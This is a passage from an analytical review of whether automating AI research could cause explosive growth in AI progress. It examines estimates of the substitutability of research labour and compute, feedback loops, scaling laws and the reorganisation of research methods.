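efficiency return = λη / (1 − φ)
```

The efficiency return is the number of times inference efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The task-share return is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles. An explosion requires both returns to be above one, and the smaller return determines how strongly growth eventually accelerates or slows.

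Unlike in Whitfill and Wu's result, growth can explode in Tadepalli's model even though σ is below one and φ may be too. The scarce input is human labour, and AI needs less of it as h shrinks. Aghion and colleagues also found that growth can avoid the ceiling when machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. But this only works if automation can relieve the scarcity, and Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental and training compute. If experiments were a poor substitute for thinking and the number of chips stayed constant, research effort would still have an upper limit, however high both returns were.

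### From time horizons to a forecast

To estimate the task-share return, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly the share of human-only tasks is shrinking. No public record of this exists. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only the totals.

Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, and assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. Tadepalli also assumes that, beyond about four hours, the share of researchers' working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k) (a Pareto tail). Each doubling of the time horizon then leaves humans with 2^(−k) of their remaining work. The 96 METR tasks that human professionals completed under timed conditions give a k of 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work.

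In METR's January 2026 data, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which the model excludes. Combining this rate with k, a σ of 0.61 and research staff growth of about 2.4-fold a year at leading laboratories gives a task-share return of 3.45.

The estimate of the efficiency return is less certain. The most relevant evidence is the inference compute a model needs to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for better hardware, this fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, but that figure comes from a few open models over a short period. Tadepalli gives it half the weight in an average with three estimates of training efficiency, one of which is less than a tenth as large. The resulting growth rate for efficiency is 0.92 log points a year. Research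 staff grew by 0.86 log points a year, so the estimated return is 1.07.

Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Task-share return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

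An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because it depends on distributions chosen to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely constraint, since the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. In 37% of draws, AI takes over tasks fast enough for an explosion but does not become efficient enough. The reverse happens in 7%.

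Knowing the growth rate of inference efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing σ would remove only 2%, even though σ ranges from 0 to 0.83. σ matters little because the task-share return exceeds the level an explosion requires even when tasks must be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0). In that case, with the other inputs at their central values, the return would still be about 1.35. When no explosion occurs in this model, the usual cause is therefore a shortage of AI labour, and poor substitution between human and automated tasks matters much less.

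That conclusion depends on how well short software tasks represent AI research. The estimate of k uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, while a research project can last months. If Tadepalli starts the tail at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52, which would cut the task-share return to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope. AI may take longer to automate tasks without these features than their length alone would suggest.

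The efficiency return also depends on what counts as a research input. The central estimate counts only staff. Adding experimental compute, which has grown faster, raises the growth of research inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 log points a year and lowers the efficiency return to 0.8. But the model may understate what very capable AI could do. In the model, an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task, and people keep some share of the work at every level of technology.

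### Growth spurts

AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can make progress accelerate and then stall. In their model, overall efficiency depends on two sub-algorithms, and AI helps to improve only the second. If both are necessary and total compute is the sum of what each uses, Amdahl's law applies. For example, if each initially uses half the compute in a training run, making the second 10 times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and no further improvement to the second can raise it beyond twice its original level.

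The feedback loop also weakens. At first, a better second algorithm makes AI noticeably more capable, and more capable AI improves that algorithm faster. Once the first algorithm uses nearly all the compute, improving the second hardly raises capability, so the AI barely gets better at finding the next improvement. Progress can pick up again if AI learns to improve the first algorithm.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel uses 50% of the chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by many factors of ten and may still have much more room to improve.

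AI should help most where checking a result takes little compute, as when a developer tries to make a finished model run faster. New model architectures take far more compute to test. An acceleration in algorithmic progress that came only from the easily tested parts would therefore be weak evidence of an explosion. Data on which components are improving, and how much compute each still uses, would be better evidence of how long the acceleration could last.

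### When the slow input speeds up

If physical compute is held constant, a chip shortage can only get worse. But over longer periods, the supply of chips also depends on AI. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and it may help design better chips.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyse such loops with a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector can raise the productivity of research in others, and higher economic output can finance more research in all of them. In Cunningham and colleagues' version for AI, the accumulating inputs are algorithmic efficiency, data and the three uses of compute. Each entry in a table called the *feedback matrix* is the percentage by which one input accumulates faster when the stock of another rises by 1%.

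A case with only two inputs, algorithms and chips, shows how the matrix works:

| Effect of 1% more | on the speed of algorithmic progress | on the speed of adding chips |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Chips | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Neither input can sustain an acceleration alone, because 1% more of it speeds up its own accumulation by only 0.6%. But 1% more of either input also speeds up the other's accumulation by 0.5%. If both rise by 1%, each accumulates 1.1% faster, so their growth rates keep rising. If the cross-effects were 0.3%, the total would be 0.9% and growth would slow down.

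The totals of 1.1 and 0.9 are the largest eigenvalues of these two matrices. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular mix of inputs, which in this symmetrical case is an equal rise in both. In general, growth becomes explosive when the largest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix is above one. If each of two inputs has diminishing returns on its own, this happens when the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of the amounts by which their own effects fall short of one. In the example with a total of 1.1, the first product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

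For AI, Cunningham and colleagues turn the eigenvalue condition into a sum of three channels:

```
algorithms → capability → algorithms
+ capability → output → training compute and data → capability
+ capability → output → experimental and inference compute → algorithms → capability
> 1
```

The strength of each loop is the product of the effects along it, adjusted for ideas getting harder to find wherever the loop passes through algorithmic research. "Output" can mean the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company, and the condition assumes that 1% more output adds 1% to the rate at which compute and data accumulate. If capability has no effect on output, the last two channels disappear and only the software loop remains. The second channel doesn't need better algorithms, since more chips and data alone can make AI more capable and profitable.

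In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's condition on the task share, and it likewise does not resolve the difficulty with inputs that automation does not supply.

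Poor substitution makes the eigenvalue condition harder to satisfy because the entries in the matrix change. If algorithms improve much faster than chips accumulate, further improvements in algorithms have less effect, and progress depends on how fast chips accumulate. That depends on a loop in which more chips raise capability, capability raises revenue, and revenue pays for more chips. If 1% more chips raises the rate of accumulation by less than 1% through this loop, chip growth slows, and capability growth slows with it. If it raises the rate by more than 1%, chip growth accelerates and the growth ceiling rises. An input outside every loop keeps its own growth rate and continues to limit all the others.

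Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress without the others. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, with acceleration more likely still if all three work together. These figures are judgements and don't estimate speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, so an explosion that needed more chips could take much longer than one that needed only better code.

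The speed of the feedback loop also determines what kind of explosion is possible. Differential equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but a company has to train a new model or build a new chip before it can use it in research. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop its *generation time*. If A starts at 1 and follows the equation dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the same feedback works in steps that each take one unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every step.

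Ord proves that A can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers whose speed doubles with each new generation of computers. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. Training runs and chip factories are unlikely to speed up without limit. Once the generation time reaches a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but A can no longer become infinite at a finite date.

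## How substitutable are the inputs, according to the evidence?

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ between research labour and compute from the records of leading AI companies. Their two estimates differ so much that whether a software intelligence explosion is plausible depends on which one is right. Evidence from academic AI research, industrial research and whole economies mostly points to values at or below one, but for other pairs of inputs.

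### Staff and compute at four companies

Whitfill and Wu start from the assumption that a company does its research as cheaply as it can. By the definition of σ, its ratio of compute to staff then follows relative prices:

```
ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)
```

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Plotting the compute-to-staff ratio against relative prices therefore gives a line with slope σ.

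The data contain 27 observations, each for one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. All the variables involve some guesswork. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Financial statements give reliable wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI up to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They estimated the price of compute from the rental rate of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for the chips' speed.

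Research compute is the least reliably measured variable. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's known models and assumed that research compute was one third of this total for every company in every year. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the data, the standard error rose to 0.66, but the estimate was still more than two standard errors above one. If the estimate is right, researchers can readily replace compute, and a fixed stock of chips does not limit the speed of algorithmic progress.

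### Experiments that grow with the models

This estimate treats a unit of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and in 2024. But some techniques depend on scale, so researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the latest models, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

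```
E = x × K/T
```

T is training compute, and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of the full one, x is 1,000. As long as x stays constant, its value does not affect the estimate of σ.

One experiment now costs r × T/x. Putting experiments in place of compute in the company's cost calculation gives

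```
ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T
```

The coefficient on relative prices is still σ, but the regression now holds training compute constant. The estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves but a frontier model needs ten times as many calculations, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. When the input is measured in raw compute, spending shifted towards the input that was getting cheaper, as would happen if the inputs were substitutes. The same shift is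 consistent with complements when the input is measured in experiments, because experiments were getting more expensive.

### What the one-third assumption builds in

If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is x/3 for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this in a footnote and warn that the experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

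A little algebra shows how much depends on the assumption. Replacing K with T/3 in the equation above and rearranging gives

```
ln H = constant + σ × ln T − σ × ln(w/r)
```

Research compute drops out of the experiments estimate, which depends only on headcounts, prices and training compute. The estimate is close to zero because, at a given level of training compute, companies did not employ fewer people when staff were relatively expensive. This is some evidence about hiring, but little evidence about how well researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, because the data contain no independent measure of experiments.

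The rearranged equation also predicts that, with a σ of zero, headcount should not have changed, because new staff would have had no experiments to run. This looks wrong, since Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's own figures showing that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Perhaps many of the new employees worked on products and sales, or the companies were running more experiments per model. Researchers may also have been partly replacing experiments that had become too expensive, in which case σ is above zero. The regression doesn't reveal the conflict because it leaves the coefficient on training compute free, although the model requires it to be 1 − σ.

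A constant error in the ratio of research to training compute would change only the constant in the equation, but the estimate of σ would be biased if the ratio moved with prices. Suppose that, at a given level of training compute, the ratio rose by δ% whenever staff became 1% more expensive relative to compute. The true σ would then be −0.10 + δ, so a δ of 1.1 would bring it to one. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 implies a ratio of nine instead of a third. If the ratio was much lower in 2014, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates are probably too low.

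The assumption also weakens an argument for preferring the experiments version. Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should leave σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. However, they calculated research compute from training compute, so the two move together by construction and share any errors in the data. Adding training compute could therefore change the estimate substantially even if the raw-compute version were correct.

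### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Variation | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |
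| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The experiment-based estimates of σ are all near zero or negative, as one might expect if they share a built-in cause. The raw-compute estimates vary more. The one for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the data cannot rule out a σ of one or less.

Only the last row has a raw-compute estimate below one. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but in their model a σ of 0.89 and a σ of 2.58 lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, so the effective price of compute falls faster than the rental rate, which is a good reason to adjust the price. But better algorithms also raise the effective *quantity* of compute, and a consistent adjustment has to include both.

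Suppose, for illustration, that staff become more expensive relative to compute by 0.5 log points a year and compute per employee rises by 1.3, which gives a slope of 2.6. Algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.0. Adding that 1.0 only to the growth in the relative price lowers the slope to 1.3/1.5, or 0.87. Adding it to the growth in compute per employee as well gives 2.3/1.5, or 1.53. Adding the same growth to both moves a slope that starts above one towards one, but can't take it below one. Whitfill and Wu describe adjusting only the price, so the 0.89 is weak evidence that the inputs are complements.

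A more serious problem is that nearly everything in the data follows a steady trend. Compute became cheaper while compute per employee rose, so any other reason companies wanted more compute looks like a response to its price. During the same decade, AI companies learned that larger models work predictably better, and investors gave them far more money to build them. Both would push the raw-compute estimate up. The data cover only four companies, so they contain little independent variation to separate these causes, and the standard errors are unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings "inconclusive", which seems right. Someone who already thought σ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2 has little reason to change their mind after reading the study.

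### Scientists and compute in computer vision

Comparing projects from the same period avoids some of the problems with trends. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, did this for image classification and object detection, two standard computer vision tasks. They used 136 results from papers published between 2012 and 2021. For each result, they estimated the model's training compute and measured how much the model improved on the baseline models researchers used at the time.

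The researchers' contribution is harder to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' track records. The network had to compress its information about each team into a single number, which they used as the team's "human capital". In the combined data, 1% more compute is associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30%.

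One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and human capital, by checking how well projects with a lot of one input and little of the other performed. These projects would do worse than the separate effects of the two inputs predict if the inputs were complements, and better if they were substitutes. Neither effect was strong. The estimates of σ cluster tightly around one, and are slightly above one for the tasks with the most data.

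This is more reassuring about the method than Whitfill and Wu's results, but it bears less directly on the question. The data include only the compute used to train the published models, not the compute used in earlier experiments. The formula is also an approximation that works best when σ is close to one and the mix of inputs is not extreme, so we can't use it to predict what would happen with a thousand times as much research labour. Human capital has no natural unit, so the estimate of σ depends on the scale chosen for it.

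The study also provides evidence about the starting share, since its estimates imply that a laboratory spending efficiently would put 29% to 44% of its budget into compute. Equipment's share is 3% to 20% in most fields of American science and engineering. With a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling on research speed is about 60 times its current level if compute's share is 44%, and about 490 times if it is 29%.

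### Research equipment in general

Outside AI, the closest parallel is substitution between researchers and their equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, built a measure of US research capital from 1968 to 2019 and measured research output by patent applications. They estimate a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and research labour. If each input started with a share of one half, holding capital constant would limit research to between 5 and 16 times its initial speed, however much labour was added.

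Growiec and colleagues also argue that research productivity has slowed because the capital needed to find ideas has become scarce. Economists usually attribute the slowdown to ideas getting harder to find. If the scarcity explanation holds for AI too, a model that attributes the entire slowdown to harder ideas will underestimate the benefit of more compute.

The estimate is for a whole country, and research capital includes laboratories and instruments as well as computers. A machine learning researcher who is short of computing power can often run a smaller experiment, while a chemist can't make up for a missing spectrometer with more thought. But the patent counts include many inventions that needed little equipment. It isn't clear whether these differences would make σ higher or lower for AI research.

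### Model size and training data

The evidence is much better for two inputs to training: the size of a model and the amount of data. Developers can vary both and measure the result. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind summarised many such training runs in a formula now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of their models:

```
L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β
```

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because language is not fully predictable. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) treats the formula as a production function and gives the fitted exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

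The elasticity of substitution follows from the formula. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% smaller and adds u% more data to keep the loss the same. The ratio of data to parameters rises by (1 + u)%. What one more parameter is worth in tokens is

```
R = (α × a / N^(1 + α)) / (β × b / D^(1 + β))
```

R rises by (1 + α)% because the model is smaller, and by another (1 + β)u% because there is more data. The elasticity is the rise in the ratio divided by the rise in R:

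```
σ = (1 + u) / ((1 + α) + (1 + β)u)
```

When data is very scarce, u is close to zero and σ is 1/(1 + α), or 0.75. When parameters are very scarce, u is very large and σ is 1/(1 + β), or 0.78. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer who minimizes loss for a given amount of compute will choose a mix where u is one and σ is 0.76.

Because σ does not depend on the scale of output, the result also applies to any measure of capability that depends only on the loss.

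A σ of 0.76 allows a lot of substitution before the ceiling limits progress. Starting from the best mix of model size and data, a developer with no more data could eliminate at most 45% of the reducible loss (the part above L₀) by making the model larger. If data could grow too, the same reduction would take about 50 times the original training compute. Besiroglu and colleagues see the separate terms for model size and data as a sign that developers can use compute to make up for scarce data, which is true only up to this limit.

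The exponents describe the models and training methods of 2022, and Kasy notes that a series of studies has revisited these scaling laws. Their exact values have little effect on σ, which would be between 0.71 and 0.80 if both exponents were anywhere between 0.25 and 0.4. It would exceed 0.9 only if both were below about 0.11. But the formula gives a σ below one for *any* positive exponents, so fitting it to data cannot test whether the inputs are complements. The evidence that they are complements depends on how well this kind of formula fits compared with formulas that allow a σ above one.

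The formula also describes only one pair of inputs, model size and data. Both use training compute, and the training method stays the same. So we can't infer from a σ of 0.76 whether better algorithms can replace training compute, or whether researchers can replace experiments.

### Values from the wider economy

According to Tadepalli, no one has estimated σ between human and AI researchers. Forecasters instead use values that draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across an economy. Davidson's takeoff model uses 0.67, Epoch AI's GATE model of automation uses 0.61, with a range of 0.17 to 0.83, and a model by Korinek and Suh uses 0.5.

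In one prominent estimate, Oberfield and Raval (2021) put σ at 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models the effect of AI on workers in developing countries, cites this range but cautions that it concerns traditional capital, not AI.

The wider literature is less settled than the forecasters' choices suggest. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, but they estimate it would be 0.3 without three problems: journals and researchers publish some results more readily than others, many studies rely on differences between countries, and many leave out the condition that describes how firms choose their capital.

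If a fixed input starts with a share of one half, the ceiling is 512 when σ is 0.9 and about 1.3 when σ is 0.3. The forecasters' values of σ lie between the two averages, where the ceiling ranges from 2 to about 4. This literature could support a much wider range, so a forecast that varies σ only between 0.5 and 0.7 understates the uncertainty.

Even a precise figure for capital and labour might not apply to AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites Hendrik Houthakker's 1955 result that an economy can have a σ of one even if no firm in it can substitute at all. Suppose every factory needs a fixed number of workers per machine, but the number differs between factories. When wages rise, the factories that need the most workers per machine close and the others take over their customers. The country then uses more machines per worker, although no factory has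 changed its methods. An AI company can likewise shift its budget from projects that need a lot of compute to projects that need little. Its σ may therefore be well above that of any single project, and we can't tell from an economy-wide figure whether that figure is closer to the company's σ or a project's.

"Capital" also lumps together buildings, lorries and computers, which may differ greatly in how well they replace people. And σ may be different when the mix of inputs is very lopsided. Capital per worker usually grows by a few per cent a year, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands within a few years.

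### How to measure it directly

An AI company could settle much of this question by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, which is that prices, investors and changing beliefs about scale determined the mix of inputs. Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomised trials.

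However, small changes would reveal little. The next table shows the speed-up from adding researchers while compute stays constant, assuming that both inputs start with equal shares and that doubling both would double the speed of progress.

| σ | 2 times the researchers | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

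A trial that doubled the number of researchers would have to distinguish a 33% speed-up from a 47% one. Research results vary far too much for that unless very many teams take part. With a hundred times the researchers, the difference would be obvious, but no company can hire on that scale for an experiment.

Cutting compute is cheaper and, under the same assumptions, just as informative. If a team had only a tenth of its usual compute, its progress would fall to 18% of its normal speed if σ is 0.5, 32% if σ is 1 and 46% if σ is 2.58. The team would need to work in isolation, because copying what better-equipped colleagues had learned would make compute look less important than it is.

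Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheaper test that uses AI labour instead of human labour. A company can run a hundred times as many AI agents on a problem without hiring anyone, so it could test the right-hand column of the table. However, the result would be specific to those agents. If they were worse than people at designing small, informative experiments, compute would appear harder to replace than it is for human researchers, and a better model might change the answer. A trial lasting a few weeks would also miss any gains from reorganising research around scarce compute, which could take much longer.

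The easiest way to estimate substitutability is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. The inputs are complements if the product of the first two speed-ups is less than the third, and substitutes if it is more. For example, answers of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.8 would indicate complements, because 1.4 × 1.2 is 1.68. This test works whatever the returns to scale, but it depends on small differences between guesses. Asking about tenfold changes would separate the cases better, although managers have less experience to base those answers on.

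Companies could also publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents each year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, no public data exist on how much research spending goes into running AI agents. But they cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That shift in the mix of inputs is far larger than any in Whitfill and Wu's data. Researchers could learn more about σ from it than from the whole previous decade if they also had a measure of how much it sped up research.

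The table lists the estimates so far. The last column gives the level ceiling if one input stays fixed and starts with a share of one half.

| Inputs | Method | σ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute and staff at AI companies | Response to relative prices, Whitfill and Wu | 2.58 | none |
| Near-frontier experiments and staff at AI companies | The same, holding training compute constant, Whitfill and Wu | −0.10 (in effect 0) | 1 (no gain) |
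| Training compute and scientists in computer vision | Comparison of published models, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 1 | none at exactly 1 |
| Model size and training data | Derived from the Chinchilla formula, with exponents from Kasy | 0.75 to 0.78 | about 8 to 12 |
| Research capital and research labour in the US | National data and patent applications, Growiec and colleagues | 0.7 to 0.8 | 5 to 16 |
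| Capital and labour in US manufacturing | Oberfield and Raval, cited in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 to 5 |
| Capital and labour, 121 studies | Average before and after corrections, Gechert and colleagues | 0.9 before, 0.3 after | 512 before, 1.3 after |
| AI and human research labour | No estimate; forecasters' values listed by Tadepalli | 0.5 to 0.67 | depends on the tasks AI can do |

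## Can research be reorganised around a scarce input?

All the ceilings so far assume that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes. Forethought points out that economists often estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of only about two. A laboratory with thousands of times as much labour and the same number of chips would have good reason to change how it does research. If it kept finding methods that suited its new mix of inputs, it might never reach the ceiling.

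### New methods for a new mix

A research method usually suits a particular ratio of researchers to chips. If a team works by training fifty models and comparing them, having ten times as many people will make little difference. But the larger team could switch to a method that uses more thought per experiment, such as working out in advance which five of the fifty runs are worth doing.

In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003), Charles Jones proposed that whole economies adapt in this way. Most estimates of σ between capital and labour are below one, and equipment such as computers has become steadily cheaper relative to other goods. These facts are hard to reconcile with the steady growth of American income per person, whose rate had shown no trend for 125 years. Jones's explanation was that σ is below one in the short run, while firms use the methods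 they know, and equals one in the long run, when they can discover others.

He admits that a value of exactly one looks "somewhat arbitrary". To justify it, both this paper and Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, turn to the way ideas are distributed. In the simplest version, every method uses its inputs in fixed proportions. Applied to AI research, a method lets L researchers with K chips produce

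```
R = the smaller of a × L and b × K
```

results a year, where a is the most results per researcher and b the most results per chip. To get R results, the laboratory needs a method with an a of at least R/L and a b of at least R/K. Jones assumes that a and b are independent and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which better methods get rarer at a steady rate. If one method in 32 reaches a certain standard, for example, one in 32 of those will be twice as good again. In suitable units, the fraction of methods that are good enough in both respects is

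```
(R/L)^(−α) × (R/K)^(−β)
```

Higher values of α and β mean that good methods are rarer. A laboratory that knows N methods can expect about one of them to be good enough when this fraction is 1/N. Solving for R gives

```
R = N^(1/(α + β)) × L^(α/(α + β)) × K^(β/(α + β))
```

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so σ is one even though no single method allows any substitution. Jones also simulated a century of growth with nearly a million methods, each with a σ of 0.5. Output per worker grew by 1.92% a year on average, close to the 2% the theory predicts.

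The result depends on the assumption that a and b are independent. Growiec (2006) dropped it and derived a wider family of long-run functions that includes both CES and Cobb-Douglas. In the extreme case where the methods that get the most out of researchers always get the most out of chips too, a single method is best for every mix of inputs. Nobody then has a reason to switch methods, so the long-run σ is as low as that method's own.

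Direct evidence for a long-run σ of one is also thin. Forethought notes that long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones. But Jones cites the economist Pol Antràs, who warns that estimates close to one typically come from studies that ignore technological change, which biases the estimates towards one.

### How quickly could a laboratory adapt?

Forethought applies Jones's idea to a company that suddenly has millions of AI researchers. At first they add little, because the company still works as it did before. Once it has reorganised, there may be no hard bottleneck. An economy can take decades to reorganise, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs might need only days or weeks.

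Some of the usual delays should disappear, because an AI laboratory mostly has to rewrite code, whereas a manufacturer may have to wait for its old machines to wear out. But the Cobb-Douglas formula holds only while the laboratory knows enough methods to suit every mix of inputs. With a fixed stock of N methods, it can get no more results per chip than its most compute-efficient method allows, which is about N^(1/β).

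For example, suppose a laboratory knows a million methods, α and β are both 5, and L and K both start at 1. The best method for this mix produces about 4 results a year, and the most compute-efficient method could produce about 16. With unlimited researchers and no new methods, research would speed up about fourfold. Doubling the limit of 16 results a year would take 32 times as many methods.

The speed of adaptation therefore depends on what it takes to discover new research methods. If thinking is enough, a large AI workforce could quickly add to the stock of methods. But some methods can only be tested by using the scarce input. For example, checking whether experiments on tiny models predict what happens in large ones requires training large ones.

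Automated researchers may also be slow to learn new ways of working. In the discussion of Ryan Greenblatt's *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up* (2026), one commenter argues that language models acquire deep skills only when developers train a new version, so fast reasoning would not help them master an unfamiliar kind of research any sooner. Another thinks judgement about which experiments to run comes almost entirely from experience of similar experiments. Greenblatt, however, suspects the AI Futures Project's model underestimates the speed of takeoff, partly because it leaves out a shift towards research that needs little compute and a lot of labour.

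In principle, labour could replace compute completely. Forethought imagines an unlimited number of AIs simulating experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic mentally, but adds that this is not feasible in practice. It would be especially wasteful for AIs that run on chips, because a chip needs far less computation to multiply two numbers than to run an AI that works out the answer.

### Compute and labour have already diverged

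The mix of inputs to AI research has already changed greatly. In the comments on Forethought's article, one reader estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, while the number of frontier researchers grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold. By these estimates, compute per researcher rose by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The reader argues that if compute and researchers were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck long ago.

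The formula for input shares shows how strong this argument is. If compute and labour had equal shares in 2012, compute's share after the 13 years would be:

| ρ | σ | Compute per researcher up 10,000-fold | Up 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.5% | 1% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 14% | 9% |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 28% | 24% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

If ρ were −0.4, a company that spent efficiently would by now have almost stopped buying extra compute and put nearly its whole research budget into staff, but compute's share of spending has grown. Assuming equal shares today and working backwards is no more plausible, because it implies that extra researchers were almost useless in 2012.

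Another commenter objects that compute also became far cheaper, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher unless the two had to be used in fixed proportions. That is a fair criticism of comparing quantities alone, but shares of spending already reflect prices. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's article, calls the historical argument against a simple CES function of labour and compute "pretty compelling", and says that anyone who uses that function should assume a ρ above −0.2.

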